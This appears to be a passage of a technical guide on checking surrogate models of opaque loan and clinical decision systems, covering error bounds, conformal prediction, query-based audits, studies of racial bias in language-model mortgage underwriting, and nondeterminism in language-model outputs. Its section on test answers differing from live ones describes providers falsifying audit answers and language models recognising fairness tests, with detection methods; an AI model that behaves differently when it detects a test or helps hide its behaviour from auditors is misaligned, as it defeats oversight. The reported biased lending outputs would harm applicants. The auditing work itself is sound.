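n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 1,000² / (20 × 25² + 980 × 0.51²) ≈ 78

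The weighted test is therefore about as informative as an ordinary test on 78 cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes this formula as a popular heuristic. It should not replace a proper limit. The 1.0% estimate corresponds to about one error in 78 cases, for which the binomial limit would be 5.9%.

A sounder limit combines those of the two groups:

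0.5 × 13.91% + 0.5 × 2.95% = 8.4%

Each group's limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the validator can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. To be 95% confident, the validator can calculate each limit at 97.5%, which raises the total from 8.4% to about 10%. Most of that 8.4% comes from the self-employed group, so checking more of those applicants would lower it far more than checking the same number of salaried ones.

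A validator who knows only the overall error rate can still calculate a cruder bound. The new error rate is an average of weight times error over the old population, so it cannot exceed the largest weight times the old error rate. Here that is 25 × 2% = 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The bound is so high because all 20 errors could have been on the self-employed applicants, in which case the surrogate would be wrong on half of next year's applicants.

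*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes the effect of weighting in another way. In its example the largest weight is about 21, so any bound that scales with this weight is as loose as if the test had about 21 times fewer cases. By that measure the lender's 1,000 cases would count as 40, about half the effective sample size.

If the test contains no self-employed applicants with short records, their weight would be 0.50/0, which is undefined. The surrogate could be wrong about all of them, and no weighting of the other cases would reveal it. The validator therefore cannot set an upper limit below 100% on the surrogate's error rate for this group without using knowledge of the system or submitting queries to it.

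### How many cases it takes to learn a rule

Learning theory provides a limit that needs no separate test, in exchange for a stronger assumption about the system. Suppose the validator writes down a finite set H of candidate rules before seeing the log, and the system's true rule is one of them. The validator then picks any candidate that matches all n logged rulings. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is at most ε if

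n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates. A candidate with an error rate above ε matches n independent cases with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them matches the whole log is below |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula, which is often credited to Haussler (1988), in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*.

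As an example, suppose the system has 12 yes-or-no inputs and approves an applicant who meets a list of conditions. Each input must be "yes", must be "no" or doesn't matter, which gives 3¹² rules. One more rule, which never approves anyone, brings the total to 531,442. For an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the validator needs

(13.18 + 3.00) / 0.01 = 1,618 cases

The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* counts rules the same way and gets about 752 cases for 30 inputs, a 5% error rate and 99% confidence. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so doubling the candidate rules in the lender's example adds 69 cases.

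If a candidate matched all 19,000 of the lender's fitting cases, the limit on its error rate would be 16.18/19,000, or 0.085%. Even the crude bound would then be useful, at 25 × 0.085%, or 2.1%. But the validator should be wary of such a figure. At an error rate of 0.085%, a test on 1,000 cases should produce about one error. If the test produced 20, the most likely explanation would be that the system's rule is not among the candidates or that the log is missing an input.

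A score with adjustable weights belongs to an infinite set of rules, so ln|H| is infinite. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* replaces it with the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. A sufficient number of cases is the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For a linear score with 12 weights and a cut-off, d is 13, so about 108,000 cases are enough for the same 1% error rate and 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure for a log that stores only rulings. If the log stores exact scores, 13 independent cases are enough to solve for the formula.

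These results all assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the logged ones. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) defines a rule's error as the probability that it disagrees with the true rule on a random case from the distribution that produced the sample. For a validator, this error is one minus the predictor's fidelity on the old population.

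The bound therefore cannot help choose between the two loan rules in the opening section, which differ only on applicants with less than two years of records. If the log has no such applicants, the bound is correct for both rules, even though they can give opposite rulings for someone who started a business last year.

### Conformal prediction for rulings

An error limit describes the surrogate's predictions as a group. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible rulings for each case, and the set is large when the surrogate is unsure. Tibshirani and colleagues credit the method to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, who developed it in the 1990s and set it out in a 2005 book. The simpler version below, split conformal prediction, dates from a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

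The validator needs a surrogate that gives a probability of approval, and a calibration set of logged cases that were not used to fit the surrogate. The 1,000 test cases can serve as this set. Suppose the validator wants the output to include the system's actual ruling 99% of the time. The permitted miss rate, α, is then 1%.

1. For each of the 1,000 cases, the validator calculates a score of one minus the probability that the surrogate gave to the system's actual ruling. If the surrogate gave approval a probability of 0.9 and the system approved, the score is 0.1. If the system refused, the score is 0.9.
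2. The validator sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st score, which is also the tenth largest. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new applicant, the validator scores both possible rulings in the same way and keeps each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

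With a threshold of 0.80, a ruling stays in the set if the surrogate gives it a probability of at least 0.20.

| Surrogate's probability of approval | Score for "approve" | Score for "refuse" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Approve or refuse |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Refuse |

If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it is among the lowest 991 is therefore at least 991/1,001, or just over 99%. This guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate outputs "approve or refuse" more often, so the validator should also report how often the output is a single ruling.

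A lower target can produce an empty set, which contains neither ruling. At 95%, the threshold would be the 951st score, which must be below 0.5 because the surrogate was right on 980 of the cases. If it were 0.30, the applicant with a 0.60 probability of approval would get an empty set, because both rulings score above 0.30. The surrogate's best guess is right 98% of the time, so the method can bring that rate down to 95% only by giving no answer in some cases.

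### An average over cases

The 99% coverage (the share of new cases where the prediction set includes the actual ruling) is an average over both applicants and calibration sets. Self-employed applicants make up 2% of the old population, so the prediction sets could miss the actual ruling for half of them, include it for everyone else and still be right 99% of the time. About one in 20 calibration sets of 1,000 cases would give a threshold whose true coverage is below 98.4%.

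Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that many users want a prediction that is valid for a particular individual, but that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the population. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts that when inputs such as income are continuous, any method with such a guarantee must produce trivial sets, which for a loan ruling means answering "approve or refuse" almost every time. A validator therefore cannot tell a refused applicant that there was a 99% chance of predicting their ruling.

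The validator can guarantee coverage for a group by calculating a separate threshold from that group's calibration cases. But with 20 self-employed cases and a 99% target, the formula sets the threshold at the score in position ⌈21 × 0.99⌉ = 21, and there are only 20 scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction for every applicant in the group is "approve or refuse". The validator would need at least 99 self-employed cases for a finite threshold.

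Checking coverage separately for each correct answer matters as much as checking it for each group of applicants. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals. The researchers trained models on some hospitals to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, then calibrated and tested them on others, aiming for 90% coverage. For boosted trees with separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction set included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could miss most of the deaths and still come close to its target.

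Setting thresholds by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of the deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got both answers. These are predictions of real outcomes, so the figures don't measure fidelity, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare ruling, such as a drug-interaction alert.

The same study also shows that pooling sites can make a method look better than it is. For a neural network, the separate thresholds brought coverage in the worse-served of the two patient groups 1.2 percentage points closer to the target when the test hospitals were pooled, but only 0.04 points closer when each hospital was measured separately and the results were averaged. In the pooled data, coverage that was too high at one hospital cancelled out coverage that was too low at another. A lender with several branches should therefore calculate coverage for each branch before averaging.

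### Conformal prediction for a changed population

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to populations with a different mix of cases. They weight each calibration score, as in the error calculation above, and use a weighted percentile as the threshold. This restores the average guarantee under three conditions. The probability of each ruling, given the recorded inputs, must be the same in both populations. The validator must know the weights or estimate them from the new applicants' inputs. Finally, every kind of new applicant must have been possible in the old population.

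The first condition fails if the vendor changes the system. It can also fail if the system stays the same, as when the lender's website began admitting applicants with low reserves whom loan officers used to turn away. The second condition is easier to meet because it requires no new rulings. The validator can train a classifier to tell logged applicants from new ones and use the classifier's odds that a case is new as that case's weight.

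Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases from the original mix and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without the shift because the effective sample size was smaller. The researchers created the shift by resampling the data, so the first condition held by design.

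For the lender, the weighted method treats the new applicant's own unknown score as infinitely high and gives it a share of the total weight. For a self-employed applicant with short records, that share is 25/(1,000 + 25), or 2.4%. This exceeds the 1% of cases the method may miss, so the threshold is infinite and the output is always "approve or refuse". For everyone else, the threshold falls from the tenth-largest score to the 19th-largest. Coverage is then 100% for the self-employed half of next year's applicants and about 98% for the other half. The average is 99%, but the validator has learned nothing about the people the lender wants to attract.

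Moving from one real population to another can also break the first condition. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods, one of them weighted, on pancreatic-cancer patients from a different study, and none covered more than 85.3% against a target of 95%. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models for chronic kidney disease had a target of 90% but covered only 22% to 25% of patients from another hospital database. One of the models gave each patient there a single answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

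Both studies predicted facts about patients, and the link between a patient's test results and disease can differ between hospitals. A fixed system with a complete log applies the same rule everywhere, so its rulings still meet the first condition when the hospital changes. The third condition is then the main obstacle, because weights cannot supply rulings for kinds of patient missing from the log.

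## Querying the system where the log is silent

Querying the system can produce a ruling on a kind of case missing from the log, which weighting cannot do. In the opening section, two rules fitted the same four loans but disagreed about an applicant with debts of 25% of income and one year of records. If the validator can submit that application to the system, the answer will eliminate one of the rules.

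### Separating inputs that move together

A query can also change one input while the others stay fixed, which seldom happens in a log. Suppose every self-employed applicant in a log has an income that varies from month to month, every salaried applicant has a steady one, and the system approves the salaried applicants and refuses the self-employed. It could be refusing applicants for being self-employed, for having a varying income, for either, or only for both together. More cases of the same sort won't distinguish these four rules, but querying the system about a self-employed applicant with a steady income and a salaried applicant with a varying one will.

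| The system refuses applicants who | Query 1: self-employed, steady income | Query 2: salaried, varying income |
|---|---|---|
| Are self-employed | Refuse | Approve |
| Have a varying income | Approve | Refuse |
| Are both | Approve | Approve |
| Are either | Refuse | Refuse |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. Fannie Mae's switch from one of these inputs to the other, described earlier, shows that the difference matters in practice.

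Querying also lets the tester control inputs that the log omits, such as cash reserves. The tester has to fill in every field the system requires, so two queries cannot differ in reserves by accident. But the result holds only for the reserves the tester chose, so it is worth repeating the query with low and high values.

### Paired cases

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The tester takes a realistic case, ideally one from the log.
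2. The tester copies it and changes one input.
3. The tester submits both versions to the same release of the system, in the same format.
4. The tester repeats this with many starting cases and counts how many rulings change in each direction.

Changes in both directions need to be counted because they can cancel out in an average. If 40 of 1,000 pairs go from approval to refusal and another 40 go the other way, the average difference is zero. A surrogate that ignores the input would still be wrong about one case in each of those 80 pairs.

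### Mortgage applications with race and credit score varied

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues used paired cases to test language models as mortgage underwriters. They chose underwriting because the law regulates it strictly, though they didn't expect lenders to use general-purpose models for it.

Researchers took 1,000 real US loan applications from 2022. The public data has no credit scores, so they added a score of 640, 715 or 790. They also labelled the applicant as Black or white, and used all six combinations for each application, which made 6,000 queries. In the prompt (the text given to the model), they listed facts such as income, debts and property value, and asked whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

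OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points and cut the rate by 0.69 percentage points. Labelling the applicant as Black therefore had about the same effect as lowering the credit score by 120 points for approvals and by 30 points for rates.

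The gaps also depended on the other inputs. For an applicant with a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 0.47 points. An additive surrogate with separate terms for race and credit score would miss this dependence.

The researchers then ran the same test on seven other models.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Interest rate gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
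| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | None detected | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 9.8 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8b (2024) | None (approved everyone) | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70b (2024) | None detected | 0.24 |

All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gap ranged from zero to 32 percentage points. The gap differed by 24 points between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so results from querying one version may not hold for the next. The Llama models approved 99% to 100% of applications, which left almost no room for an approval gap, so the difference appeared only in their interest rates.

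Given up to ten attempts, Claude 3 Opus produced a usable answer for nearly all applications labelled white but for only 74% of those labelled Black. A surrogate that predicts only "approve" or "refuse" would be wrong whenever the model gave no usable answer.

Real lenders probably wouldn't state an applicant's race in a prompt, so the researchers also tested indirect signals with GPT-4 Turbo. Names that most people perceive as Black lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points, compared with names perceived as white. Using the city with the largest share of Black residents in each state, instead of the city with the smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points but had no clear effect on approvals.

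Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt before each question eliminated the approval gap and reduced the rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. It also lowered the rates suggested for white applicants by 0.11 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap, but it also cut approvals of white applicants by 4.2 points and raised their rates by 0.18 points. The prompt is therefore an input like any other, and a surrogate fitted under one wording may be wrong under another, even for applicants whom the new wording was not meant to affect.

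The results also changed with time. The researchers first queried the model in April 2024, and when they repeated the main experiment that July, the gaps had grown to 13.5 points for approvals and 0.44 points for rates. The standard errors on the approval gaps were about half a point, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the increase. The provider may have changed the model in between.

Bowen and colleagues also compared GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates with those real lenders had charged, using another 1,000 loans for which they had the borrowers' actual credit scores and leaving race out of the prompt. For each extra percentage point that lenders had charged above the benchmark rate, the model's suggested rate was 0.55 points higher on average. These loans had all been approved, so they can't be used to test the model's approval decisions. In the July 2024 version of the study, *Measuring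 and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, the model agreed with lenders on 92.3% of approval decisions. But lenders approved 92% of the sampled applications, so answering "approve" every time would have done about as well.

A linear formula with three inputs (credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to property value) reproduced 62% of the variation in the model's suggested rates. This is a better guide to the model's predictability than the comparisons with lenders, which show only how closely it resembles them.

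The same loans also show how a log can mislead. Although the prompt left out race, the suggested rates were 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers. Controlling for the formula's three inputs reduced the gap to 0.06 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who saw only the average rates by race might have concluded that the model was using race.

### Patient names in emergency triage

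Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied the same design to newer models and included a clinical task. They wrote 40 names into each of 12 descriptions of emergency patients, making 480 versions. Each name signalled the patient's gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. Within each description the medical facts stayed the same, so the appropriate urgency did too. They did not score the answers against a correct one.

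Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each patient from 1 to 5, decided whether to escalate the case, and ranked patients in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for parallel tests in lending and hiring. The models escalated 36% of the triage cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups, 12 of them in triage, showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

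The researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to find out how small an effect they could have detected. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The study could not rule out a ranking penalty smaller than 0.232 positions, and that limit is more than three times the largest penalty reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. The study also used only 12 patient descriptions, and few of them may have been close enough to the escalation threshold for a name to change the decision.

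List order mattered at least as much as the names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, although the researchers could not show that this was reliably larger than the biggest demographic effect. They also tried two rewordings of the instructions, in hiring only, and detected no difference. The racial gap seemed to reverse under one rewording only because the Black and white names in that part of the test were attached to different applications. Every comparison should therefore use the same set of starting cases.

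Vohra and Ravikiran also found no gap in lending decisions, whereas Bowen and colleagues had found a small one using names. Newer models may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different applications, names and prompts. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 paired job postings each and found that racial bias had reversed direction between model generations.

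A finding of no effect also applies only to the prompt tested. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, tested 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Google's Gemma 3 treated applicants with Black-associated names the same as the others. But when a second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, it found versions that disadvantaged those applicants, even without explicit requests for bias.

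### Testing expected relations

Many useful tests check a relation that should hold between two rulings, so the validator doesn't need to know the correct ruling in either case. For example, higher income should never turn an approval into a refusal. To test this, the validator draws approved applications from the log, raises the income in each, resubmits them and looks for refusals. Similar tests can check that a longer credit history never hurts an applicant, or that the order in which a patient's medications are listed doesn't change an alert.

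*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes the general form of this test. The auditor writes the relation as a statement that is true or false for any set of inputs and outputs, then submits queries until one violates it or the budget runs out. A single violation disproves the relation, but proving it would require testing every possible input, which is impractical even for the 12-input scorecard described earlier.

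Le Merrer and colleagues say that if N queries produce no violation, the estimated probability of finding one is typically below 1/N. The binomial limit from the previous section is more cautious, at about 3/N with 95% confidence. If 300 approved applicants all remain approved after a 10% rise in income, the validator can be 95% confident that such a rise would cause a refusal for at most about 1% of similar applicants. The rise could still cause refusals among other kinds of applicants, for example in a loan programme with an income ceiling that none of the 300 came near.

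Reasoning from precedent requires the system to be monotone. If it passes this test for each input, a validator has better grounds for using its past rulings to predict its rulings on new cases.

### Searching for a threshold

The log in the opening section showed an approval at 38% debt and a refusal at 43%, so the cut-off lies somewhere between the two. Bisection can narrow that range quickly.

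1. The validator takes the approved application, changes only its debt figure to 43%, and confirms that the system now refuses it. This is necessary because the two logged applicants may have differed in other ways.
2. The validator submits the same application with a debt figure halfway between the highest approved value and the lowest refused one.
3. The ruling replaces one end of the range, and the validator repeats step 2 until the range is narrow enough.

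If the true limit is 40%, the search goes as follows.

| Query | Debt, % of income | Ruling | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.50 | Refuse | 38.00–40.50 |
| 2 | 39.25 | Approve | 39.25–40.50 |
| 3 | 39.88 | Approve | 39.88–40.50 |
| 4 | 40.19 | Refuse | 39.88–40.19 |
| 5 | 40.03 | Refuse | 39.88–40.03 |
| 6 | 39.95 | Approve | 39.95–40.03 |

Each query halves the range, so narrowing a range of width w to a width of at most ε takes

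k = ⌈log₂(w/ε)⌉

queries. Here w is 5 points, so a precision of 0.1 points takes six queries after the first check, and 0.01 points takes nine.

Bisection assumes that the ruling changes only once within the range. If the system approves, refuses, approves and refuses again as debt rises, it will find one of the three changes and miss the other two. The result also applies only to one kind of applicant. In a scorecard, a strong credit history can offset higher debts, so the debt limit differs between applicants. The validator should therefore repeat the search with several starting cases. If the limit is 40% for all of them, it is probably a separate rule.

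### Sampling where the log is thin

Paired cases and threshold searches are useful for specific questions, but measuring fidelity across a whole region requires a random sample from it. For self-employed applicants with short records, the validator would need about 15,000 ordinary applications to collect the 299 error-free cases required to show an error rate below 1%, but could submit 299 queries instead.

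The validator describes the applicants the lender expects, draws a random sample of realistic cases, and records the surrogate's prediction for each before submitting the case to the system. If all 299 predictions are right, the combined limit for next year, when half the applicants will be of this kind, falls from 8.4% to about 2%. This holds only if the made-up applicants resemble the real ones, because the binomial formula accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a mistaken description of the population.

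If the surrogate makes many errors, the validator can add the queries to the surrogate's fitting data, refit it and test it on a fresh sample. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which the auditor makes up an input, records the system's output and refits the surrogate until the budget runs out. The query-only audit of stroke models described earlier is a successful example.

The validator usually learns more per query from cases on which several surrogates disagree, because each answer shows that some of the surrogates are wrong. But these cases are harder than average, so their error rate isn't a sound estimate of the rate for the whole region. The validator should reserve some queries for a random sample of the region.

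### Running the system without acting on its output

A lender or hospital can send the system copies of real cases instead of made-up ones, while staff decide as before. It stores the inputs, the ruling and the system's version, but doesn't show staff the ruling. The validator records the surrogate's predictions before the rulings arrive, then compares the two.

The hypothetical lender could do this with the first new business owners who respond to its advertising. If 50 apply each week, it would have the 299 cases in six weeks, with realistic combinations of inputs in their natural proportions. The health systems that kept version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model running in the background did something similar.

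Silent running takes time, especially for rare cases. If only one patient a month is both pregnant and on dialysis, a year of silent running yields 12 rulings on such patients. It is more practical to use made-up cases for rare combinations and silent running for common ones.

### Implausible cases and restricted access

Changing one input can create an impossible case. Suppose an applicant's debt payments are 38% of income. If income rises by 10% and the payments stay the same, the ratio falls to 34.5%. A tester who raises the income but leaves the ratio at 38% unintentionally raises the debt payments too. The system may reject the inconsistent inputs, or it may give a ruling that applies to no real applicant. The tester should recalculate every field that depends on the one that changed.

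Some combinations are possible but very unusual, such as the highest credit score in the log on an otherwise very weak application. The distance measure from the section on testing can flag these. A large distance isn't a reason to discard a query, since the purpose is to explore where the log has few cases. However, someone who knows the business should check that such an applicant could exist.

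Access can be a bigger obstacle. Le Merrer and colleagues stress that an outside auditor needs permission from the law or the company, because automated queries often breach a service's terms of use. Writing about French law before the EU adopted its AI Act, they warn that a court may refuse evidence that an auditor obtained unlawfully. They also note that made-up cases avoid the privacy obligations that come with real personal data, but that a court may give less weight to conclusions drawn from a surrogate than to a violation that anyone can reproduce. A bank or hospital can avoid much of this by writing test access into the purchase contract.

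### When test answers differ from live ones

Query results are useful only if the system treats test cases as it treats live ones. It can treat them differently by accident, as when a vendor's test copy runs last year's version, or deliberately. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

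A provider may be able to pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 400 queries, 200 for each of two groups, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a point, so the provider needs to change only two answers.

A language model might also respond differently to something that looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models groups of four applications that were identical except for the name, and asked what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. They ranked the otherwise identical applications equally every time, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the study can't show whether recognising the test changed their answers.

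The log provides a check on all of this. The validator can mix logged cases in with the other queries and compare the new answers with the stored rulings. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and the auditor includes k such queries, the probability of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

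where q is the probability that the provider cannot pick out a known-answer query and leave it alone. With 400 queries and q = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Known-answer queries | 2 false answers | 20 false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |

This check is good at detecting widespread changes, such as a test copy with different settings, but weak against a few well-chosen ones. A vendor with the same log can also easily recognise the logged cases, which brings q close to zero. The formula assumes that false answers are as likely on the known cases as on the others, but a vendor that wants to hide how its system treats new business owners can answer every other query truthfully. If the log has no new business owners, testing logged cases will not expose this, however many are used.

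A mismatch doesn't prove deception either. The vendor may have updated the system since the original ruling, staff may have corrected the inputs, or the validator may have guessed a field that the log omits. The best cases to use are recent ones with saved copies of their original inputs.

Some methods make it harder for a provider to answer selectively. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a provider can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before answering any, which is a reason to send them one at a time. Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer many more cases than the auditor needs, and that the auditor retrieve some of the answers by a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were chosen. To conceal the same gap, the provider then has to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.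 This method requires the provider's cooperation, so it suits a regulator better than a bank's validator.

When the log lacks a kind of case, the best check on the system's answers to made-up cases is to compare them with live rulings once there are some. Suppose the test system approved 80% of the made-up business owners, but the live system approves only 50% of the first real ones. Either the made-up applicants were unrealistic or the test system differs from the live one. The validator can find out which by submitting the real applications to the test system. If its answers match the live rulings, the made-up applicants were the problem.

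## Predicting systems built on language models

Resubmitting a logged case is a useful check on most systems, because the same inputs should produce the same ruling. But a language model may approve an application one day and refuse an identical one the next, even if nothing has changed in between. This randomness limits how accurately anyone can predict its rulings, however long the log is.

### The ceiling from rerun variation

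When a system can rule differently on the same case, the best single prediction is its most common ruling for that case, such as approval in the opening section's example, where the chance of approval is 70%. If p is the probability of the most common ruling in each case, the highest fidelity to expect across many cases is the average of p.

As an invented example, the hypothetical lender replaces its system with a language model and receives 1,000 applications of three kinds.

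| Applications | Number | Probability of commonest ruling | Most correct predictions to expect | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0.99 | 693 | 98.0% |
| Mixed | 200 | 0.85 | 170 | 74.5% |
| Borderline | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 52.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.923 | 923 | 88.7% |

Fidelity can be at most 92.3%, so a surrogate that reaches 90% is close to the best possible here, although the same figure would be disappointing for a scorecard.

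The last column is p² + (1 − p)², the chance that two runs agree, on either the common ruling or the rare one. It is lower than the ceiling, so a good surrogate can predict the system's next ruling better than a second run can, because the second run sometimes gives the rare ruling and the surrogate always predicts the common one.

The ceiling also depends on the mix of cases. If next year's 1,000 applications include 500 borderline ones, 200 mixed and 300 clear, the ceiling falls to 76.7%, even if the system doesn't change.

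To estimate the ceiling, a validator can submit the same files several times and count how often pairs of runs on the same file disagree. This avoids the bias of averaging the share of runs that gave the most common ruling, which is too high an estimate when there are few runs. If two rulings are equally likely, the more common one makes up 62% of ten runs on average. As with the identical rows discussed earlier, when there are two possible rulings, the best predictor's error rate is between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. In the example, 11.3% of pairs disagree, so the error rate is between 5.6% and 11.3%. The true figure is 7.7%.

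Ten runs on a single file give only a rough estimate of how often its ruling would change. Even if all ten agree, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a different ruling is 26%. Ten runs on each of 300 files give a much better estimate of the average chance across files.

A log usually has one run per case, so it can't be used to separate the surrogate errors caused by the system's randomness from those with other causes. Running the system several times on each case makes this possible. If randomness limits fidelity to 92% and the surrogate reaches 80%, the 12-point gap comes from missing inputs, a poor surrogate or some other problem that the validator may be able to fix.

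### Why the same file can get different rulings

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word fragment a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the only options are "approve" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1, the model picks "approve" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of 0, it takes the option with the highest score, so the answer should never vary.

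In practice, a language model often produces different texts from the same input at fixed settings, partly because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A provider's servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites research that attributes some of the variation at fixed settings to this effect. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied text fragments the model ranks higher. Every later fragment depends on that choice, so the rest of the text can differ too.

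The unrecorded inputs, u, may therefore include how busy the provider's servers were, which a customer can't log. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) lists further causes of varying outputs, including hardware bugs, wrong settings and errors in the compiled code that picks the next fragment. In its tests at a temperature of 0, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, compared with under a tenth for the smaller llama3.1-8b.

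### Measured variation in finance and medicine

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested language models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At a temperature of 0, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 100% consistent. Consistency was 56% to 100% for models with 40 to 70 billion parameters and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion. Consistency also depended on the task. When the temperature for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0 to 0.2, consistency fell to 56.25% on questions answered from retrieved documents but stayed at 100% for summaries and database queries.

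On this basis, the study rates the smallest models as suitable for all regulated tasks and the largest as non-compliant. This is a strong conclusion to draw from only one model of the largest size, which may differ from the others in more than size. The figures also appear to count only exact repeats of the output as consistent, so two refusals with differently worded reasons could count as inconsistent. Even 16 identical runs are consistent with a different output up to 17% of the time, by the binomial limit.

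Clinical decisions seem to be more stable, at least when the answer is a choice between fixed options. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each case to 12 models ten times at a temperature of 1. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. The correlation between a model's variability and physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005 and never exceeded 0.29, so a validator can't find the unstable cases by asking doctors which ones are hard.

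*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times. The share of questions a model answered the same way every time ranged from 92.3% to 100%. One model, JEV, was 88.3%, 88.0% and 88.1% accurate in the three runs, but its answer changed on 24 questions. Changes from wrong to right largely offset changes from right to wrong, so stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable rulings.

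JEV also returned a probability for its chosen answer. This probability was identical in all three runs for only 45% of the questions, but the average change between runs was about 0.015. If a system provides such a probability, the log should store it, because scores of this kind made the scorecard easy to recover, and a near tie between two options suggests that the ruling may change.

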